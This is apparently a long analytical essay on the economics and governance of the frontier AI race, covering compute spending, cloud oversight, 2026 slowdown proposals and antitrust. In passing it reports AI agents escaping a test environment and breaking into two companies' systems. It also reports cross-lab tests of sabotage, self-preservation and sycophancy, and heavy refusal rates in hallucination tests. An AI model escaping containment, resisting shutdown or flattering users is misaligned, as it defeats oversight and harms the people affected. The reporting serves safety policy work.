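More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four competitors than against one.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team divided by e. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. Another team affects the outcome only if it ranks first or second. In Microsoft's own comparisons, its models rank slightly behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its entry would so far have changed little in this version of the race model.

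Armstrong and colleagues assign each team's capability at random, but real developers have to buy much of theirs. A supplier could therefore change the result by serving one team before another, or narrow the leader's advantage by selling good processors to everyone. If the lead fell from 0.4 to 0.2, with e still at 0.5, the leader's safety would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Cutting off the leader's closest competitor could have the opposite effect.

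The model also fixes the number of teams from the start, so it cannot explain why a customer would become a competitor. It determines who finishes first and how carefully, but not when. It therefore supports the worry that extra developers make a race more dangerous, but provides no evidence that they make it faster.

### Integration without another competitor

A model developer can merge with an application firm without adding a competitor to the frontier race, as SpaceX did when it bought Cursor. Such a merger can also eliminate the supplier's profit margin that the application paid on every request.

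*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out when this benefits society. In its two-period setup, an application firm first adapts one developer's model, and then a new developer offers another at a low fee. The application firm can switch, but its experience makes the first model cheaper to adapt. The strength of this learning effect is denoted k.

If the first developer and the application firm merge, they drop the internal fee and adapt the model more thoroughly from the start. In the main version of the analysis, the merged firm must also keep using that model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. The figures below come from putting the paper's illustrative values into its formulas. Welfare is all firms' profits plus the benefit to users.

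| Learning (k) | Application quality, separate firms | Application quality, merged firm | Welfare, separate | Welfare, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.1, then 14.1 | 6.3, then 10.2 | 154 | 112 |
| 0.19 | 3.1, then 14.1 | 6.3, then 13.7 | 154 | 163 |

When learning is weak, the merged firm loses more by ignoring the newcomer than it gains by dropping the fee. Stronger learning increases the gain from early adaptation, and the break-even point with these values is a k of about 0.18. Users also do better if the merged firm may use the newcomer's model for some of its work, as SpaceX still allows in Grok Build.

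Xu and colleagues hold the capability of the underlying models constant, so their welfare result doesn't measure the speed of the race, but it does suggest an indirect effect. In their model, usage rises in line with quality, so the merger doubles usage in the first period. A real developer would need more processors to serve the extra usage, even though the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

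### Commitments that developers have to fill

Take-or-pay contracts can speed up a race after a developer has signed them. Suppose a developer must pay $20bn a year for computing capacity, but its customers need only $14bn of it. It could rent out the rest for $3bn. Using the spare capacity for a training run would therefore cost it only $3bn in lost rent, while the same capacity would cost $6bn under a new contract. If the developer expects the run to earn $4bn, it will go ahead only because it has already committed to the capacity.

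Spare capacity gives a developer a reason to cut prices and look for more customers. Delaying a training run saves little money, because the developer has to pay for the processors anyway.

This pressure disappears when capacity is short. If customers want all $20bn of the capacity, the developer gives up revenue for every processor it uses for training. Anthropic was in roughly this position for much of 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments are more likely to speed up the race towards the end of the decade, when much of the capacity arrives. They could also slow a developer whose sales fall short, because it might have to cut research to pay for the capacity.

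Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3tn to leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet accounts for over $1tn, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for over $800bn. Each of these two commitments is about five or six times the company's expected capital investment for 2026. The article is an automated summary of other reports, so its totals are only a rough guide.

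A cloud company with commitments this large needs customers who will use a great deal of computing. Few use more than frontier developers, so it has a reason to finance several of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their money can keep a second or third developer close to the leader when that developer might otherwise have fallen behind or sold itself.

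Shared investors could in theory slow the race, because a shareholder in two companies loses when they undercut each other. But these shareholders also sell the computing power that both companies are racing to buy. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised to spend about $250bn on Amazon's cloud services, so Amazon probably has more to gain from their growth than from their competing less.

### Computing capacity, spending and debt in 2026

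Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth slowed even as more customers tried to become independent of their suppliers, which may suggest that fear of dependency does not strongly accelerate the race. However, the rush to buy processors after ChatGPT makes 2023 a difficult year to compare with.

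Computing capacity has grown faster at the largest sites than in total. The record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Larger sites make it easier to train more capable models.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210bn on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their full-year forecasts also rose.

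| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175bn to $185bn | $195bn to $205bn |
| Microsoft | Over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115bn to $135bn | $135bn to $145bn |

The companies had spent over $515bn by the end of September. Their forecasts leave at most about $225bn for the last quarter, only slightly more than they spent in the third. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5bn in October because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. Such delays limit the race however worried a buyer is about its suppliers.

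Demand is a simpler explanation for most of this spending. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in cloud sales at both companies. Some of that demand comes from AI developers that the cloud companies finance, so the sales growth is not entirely independent evidence for this explanation.

Capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was rising by about 70% a year and cash from their operations by about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis described in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow fell to $1.2bn in the 12 months to March, from about $26bn a year earlier, The Next Web (2026) reports.

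Investors have covered much of the difference. The same five companies had raised $255bn in debt and equity by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Axios also reports concern that an AI bubble could burst and these investments might not pay off. The companies are also turning to large-scale leasing, according to FactSet (2026).

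Because suppliers finance some of their own customers, trouble at one developer could slow the whole race. If OpenAI could not pay for its computing, its suppliers would lose revenue and the value of their shares in it at the same time. Lenders might then charge every company in the industry higher interest, including developers with healthy sales.

### How much of the spending comes from fear

No company reports how much of its spending is driven by fear of a supplier, so any estimate depends heavily on judgment. A reasonable starting point is $730bn, the middle of the four companies' forecasts. About 75% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 would go directly on AI, according to forecasts cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). Applying that share to the $730bn gives about $548bn of AI spending.

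The percentages below are guesses, based on the evidence in each case, at how much of this spending could replace a supplier's product, and how much of that part the company would not have spent without a fear of depending on other companies. Low and high values are in brackets. Meta's percentages include the effect of its worry about phone platforms.

| Company | AI spending | Part that could replace a supplier | Share of that part due to fear | Spending due to fear |
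|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $128bn | 10% (5% to 25%) | 25% (5% to 50%) | $3.2bn ($0.3bn to $16bn) |
| Meta | $105bn | 40% (20% to 60%) | 10% (0% to 30%) | $4.2bn ($0 to $19bn) |
| Amazon and Google | $315bn | 10% (10% to 20%) | 2% (0% to 10%) | $0.6bn ($0 to $6bn) |
| Total | $548bn | | | $8bn ($0.3bn to $41bn) |

The central estimate is about 1.5% of the four companies' AI spending, and the high estimate is 7.5%. Even if fear explained all of Microsoft's and Meta's spending on replacing suppliers, the share would be only about 17% at the high values in the table.

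The estimate could still be several times too low or too high. It leaves out China, where fear of being refused supply has a much larger influence. It also leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasons for renting so much capacity from the cloud companies. If a third of the AI spending by Microsoft, Amazon and Google serves those two developers, and worry about suppliers made them order 5% more than they otherwise would have, that alone would add about $7bn and nearly double the central estimate.

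At a growth rate of 70% a year, spending rises by 1.5% in about ten days and by 7.5% in about seven weeks. Without fear of suppliers, the four companies would therefore have reached the same spending level between a few days and two months later. Competition between developers and demand from their customers must explain nearly all the rest.

Spending, however, is an imperfect measure of the effect on the race. Microsoft trained its first large reasoning model on roughly 8,000 processors. Even at $100,000 each, including the building and power supply, they would have cost $0.8bn, less than 1% of its AI spending in 2026. If Microsoft started that project a year or two earlier because it feared dependence, a new frontier developer joined the race sooner, at a cost too small to notice in the industry's totals.

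## Effects on safety coordination

A cloud provider knows roughly how much computing capacity a developer uses, so governments and competitors could rely on the provider to check whether the developer keeps its safety promises. But cloud providers often train competing models too, and a developer that distrusts its provider has a reason to build its own data centres, where outsiders can see much less.

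### Cloud and chip companies as checkpoints

In early 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al.) argued that computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies make advanced chips. A month later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al.) compared cloud companies to financial institutions, which have to identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments. Under its proposal, cloud companies would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers report and restrict service for those that break the rules.

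Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information for billing. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a certain amount of compute. A cloud company can usually tell training from inference by how the chips are working. But Heim and colleagues acknowledge that, without access to the customer's code and data, the company cannot tell what data the customer trains on or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities.

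A compute threshold can also miss capable models. By the rough estimate given earlier, Microsoft's training of MAI-Thinking-1 before reinforcement learning used about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, a fourteenth of the reporting threshold.

Little of the 2024 proposal had become American law by December 2026. The executive order required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers. SB 53, which California passed a year later, imposes duties on developers instead of cluster operators.

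Export controls come closest to the original idea. Since November 2026, foreign data centres have needed a licence to serve Chinese firms above a certain amount of computing, so their operators have to know who owns each customer and add up the chips it uses. However, the rule depends on a customer's nationality, not on how safely it develops AI. Chip makers may get a similar job under the Chip Security bill, which, as introduced in 2025, would make them build location checks into exported chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the bill was not yet law when Amodei asked Congress to pass it in November 2026.

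### Developers that own their data centres

Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs in its own data centres. Broadcom and TSMC know roughly how many TPUs they deliver, but not what Google does with them. Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to cover a company's internal computing, so that a developer could not avoid them by saying it had no customer. A government could require this, but Google's cloud staff would then report on Google's researchers, so an independent check would need outside inspectors.

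Oversight through cloud suppliers is also weaker when a developer uses several of them. A developer that performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations on each of three clouds uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total, although no single supplier handles 10²⁶. Splitting one large pre-training run across clouds is difficult, but experiments and much of the reinforcement learning are easier to spread. Anthropic has four main cloud suppliers, so a regulator would have to combine their records to know its total compute use.

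Integration also affects how many companies have to agree. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them comply is 73% with three developers and 53% with six. When a customer like Microsoft becomes a frontier developer on its own infrastructure, it adds another party to the agreement, one that doesn't depend on an outside infrastructure provider. Apple's decision to buy from Google had the opposite effect, because an agreement that binds Google also limits the models that Apple can build on.

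### Testing a competitor's models

Companies that supply each other can also test each other's products. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. The simulated scenarios covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong).

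Anthropic and OpenAI published their results together in late August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that OpenAI's o3 behaved best in Anthropic's tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions, which kept their error rate low but made them less useful.

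ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* explains that each company tested the other's models through the API with some safety filters relaxed, so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. This required the supplier's help, since an ordinary customer cannot ask for relaxed filters. The tests covered only public models, but some of the greatest dangers may come from models that a developer is still using internally.

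Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude after the tests but before the results were published. WIRED reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety-related requests. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

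Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations". OpenAI replied that comparing other companies' systems was industry standard and that its own API remained open to Anthropic, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. The exception shows that a supplier can separate safety testing from commercial use. But the joint tests took place before the withdrawal, so they don't show whether the exception worked afterwards.

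### Safety reasons and competitive reasons

A supplier that wants to weaken a competitor can easily give safety or distillation as its reason. Outsiders rarely see the usage records that would show whether that is the real reason, but some other evidence would help.

| Evidence | More likely with a real safety or distillation concern | More likely with a competitive motive |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Every customer that behaves the same way | Only customers with competing products |
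| Usage records | Huge volumes of requests designed to produce training data | Ordinary use |
| What the supplier stops | The suspicious activity | The whole service |
| When access returns | After the customer changes its behaviour | After a change of owner or a higher payment |

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for safety or competitive reasons. Anthropic kept access open for safety testing, which counts in its favour. But the published accounts describe OpenAI comparing models and writing code, not training its own models on Claude's answers (distillation). OpenAI's breach of Anthropic's terms is weak evidence of a safety motive, because a ban on developing competing products protects Anthropic's sales even when there is no danger. Competition was probably the larger reason, though OpenAI could have used the same access for distillation.

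By the same tests, the decision to cut off Windsurf also looks competitively motivated, because Windsurf regained access after its buyer changed. OpenAI's motive in the Cursor dispute remains unclear.

Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one because it can spread a model's abilities without its safeguards. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". An independent auditor with access to both companies' records could check an accusation of distillation without revealing either company's secrets to the other.

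### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. A week later, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,324 people had signed by 2 August. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). It asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

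The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by not cooperating. A developer might accept slower progress if its competitors slowed too, but it would lose customers and investors if it slowed alone.

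In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed a way out of the race: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

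In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation on 30 November and rejected a full pause. The legislation would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, a government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei also wants a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build its successors, and limits on models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards.

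The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. The short wait fits the letter's description of competitive pressure. At the current rate of releases, a 90-day wait could put Anthropic most of a model generation behind a competitor that did not wait.

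Cloud companies could check only part of this proposal. They can measure how much computing a developer uses, but Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do. They would also struggle to enforce the waiting period, because they would see only inference whether a model was helping Anthropic's researchers or serving customers. Embedded evaluators could more easily distinguish the two uses.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. He acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that developers could game the measure.

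Suppliers could be more useful under the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Each developer would log all its computing, classify it by purpose and publish the totals after an independent audit. It would then move capacity from research on stronger models to customers and safety work. In the paper's example, a developer starts with 64% of its computing in such research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They have little confidence in the details.

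An auditor could compare a developer's log with its cloud bills, though their proposal does not depend on cloud companies. If the log listed 1 billion processor-hours and the bills 1.2 billion, the developer would have left out a sixth of its computing. For a developer with its own data centres, the auditor would need site visits and records of chip purchases and electricity use. Reallocation also suits companies with take-or-pay contracts, because they can sell the capacity to customers instead of leaving it idle. When computing capacity is scarce, slowing development this way could raise revenue for a while.

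### Antitrust law

An agreement to slow down could be illegal in the United States. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their paid products more slowly than competition would have required. As evidence, they cite the July letter and the supportive replies to Amodei's September essay that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave on the day it appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

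Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. Public praise for a proposal is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. A formal promise with audits and penalties would make a slowdown more credible, but it would also make an antitrust case easier to prove.

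Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal in itself. A joint promise to stop developing products could count as such an agreement. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, on the grounds that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

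Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend an arrangement in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor. This still carries risk if one company's failed test makes the others stop work. A law requiring all developers to stop at the same threshold would avoid most of the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

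Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation in Congress has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill.

For now, the companies have voluntary commitments. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

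Three of the six companies that made these commitments, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, sell computing or chips to others in the group. But the commitments concern each company's own controls and do not require Nvidia or SpaceX to check a customer. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud suppliers, are not among the six. The arrangement is legally safer than a joint slowdown because each company can hire an auditor without limiting its output, but it also does much less to slow the race.

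### Using suppliers to enforce an agreement

Suppliers could make a promise to slow down more credible by threatening to withhold computing power from a developer that breaks it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would gain $6bn from a secret training run and lose $20bn if its only supplier suspended service. It would then be better off complying if the chance of detection were above 30%. If it rented equally from four suppliers and only one suspended service, it would lose about $5bn, so even certain detection would not deter it. All four would have to suspend service to match the single supplier's threat.

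Joint action by suppliers has its own antitrust risk, because courts can treat an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott. It would be safer for a public agency to order the suspension, because the suppliers would then be carrying out the agency's decision.

Suppliers would also be poor judges because they have conflicting interests. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all develop models, so each might gain from finding that a customer it competes with had broken the rules. But they also earn a great deal from these customers, and several own shares in them. Anthropic supplied about a third of SpaceX's revenue in one recent quarter, which gives SpaceX a strong reason to overlook a violation by Anthropic. Auditing would also give suppliers more information about their competitors, and FTC staff have already found that one cloud company could see its partner's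 weekly revenue.

Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so it has less reason than a cloud company to favour one American developer over another. But it wants to sell more chips, and it knows much less about what happens after a sale. Nvidia would be more useful for tracking where chips go than for judging how safely developers use them.

Developers also have mixed motives. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that they may sincerely want to slow down but thinks extra time would also help them commercially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed the slowdown and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. If the leading developers and their suppliers wrote the rules together, they could set conditions that new competitors would struggle to meet.

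Enforcement through suppliers could also encourage more companies to build their own supply. In the make-or-buy example, a firm with one supplier and a 5% yearly chance of a cut-off built its own replacement if the fixed cost was below $5bn a year. If enforcement raised that chance to 10%, the firm would build at a fixed cost of up to $6bn a year. A developer that intends to comply has good reason to fear a competitor with broad powers to suspend its service, but clear rules and an independent decision would leave it with little to fear.

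The same problem exists internationally. American chip restrictions have encouraged DeepSeek to adapt its software to Huawei's processors. As that work progresses, American suppliers will have less influence over Chinese developers in any later safety agreement. Lifland and colleagues point out that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil, so the US could have some influence even without a treaty.

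### Access guarantees and their costs

Customers would have less reason to build their own models or data centres if they trusted their suppliers more. Contracts or laws could protect customers in several ways, but each protection could also make it harder to stop a dangerous customer.

| Remedy | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access for a fixed period | The customer can rely on a competitor without building a replacement | The supplier must keep serving a customer it distrusts |
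| Longer notice | The customer has time to switch | A customer that is distilling the model can continue |
| Equal treatment of all customers | The supplier cannot favour its own products | Someone has to measure the quality of service |
| Separation of customer data from the supplier's model team | The customer can share what an audit needs | Joint engineering becomes slower |

Notice periods are the simplest of these. In the make-or-buy example, an unexpected cut-off cost the firm $20bn. If a longer notice period reduced the damage to $8bn, the expected loss at a 5% yearly risk would fall from $1bn to $0.4bn. The firm would then build only if its fixed cost was below $4.4bn.

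When capacity is short, guaranteeing Anthropic access to processors might force Amazon to turn away another customer or delay its own research. Suppliers might also invest less in new capacity if they could not decide who would use it. They would therefore probably charge a higher price or require a take-or-pay commitment for a guarantee that lasts several years.

Equal treatment is hardest to apply to new models. A strict rule would have forced Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos Preview, which can find security flaws, to everyone or to nobody instead of to selected organisations. A safety exception would solve that problem, but a supplier could use it to keep its best model from competitors.

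An independent reviewer could limit such abuse. A supplier that suspected distillation or a dangerous training run could immediately suspend that activity while providing the rest of the service. The reviewer would examine the records within, say, ten days and either confirm the suspension or order the supplier to end it. Safety testing would continue throughout. The customer might still lose ten days of work to a false accusation, so the supplier should have to compensate it if the reviewer finds no good reason for the suspension.
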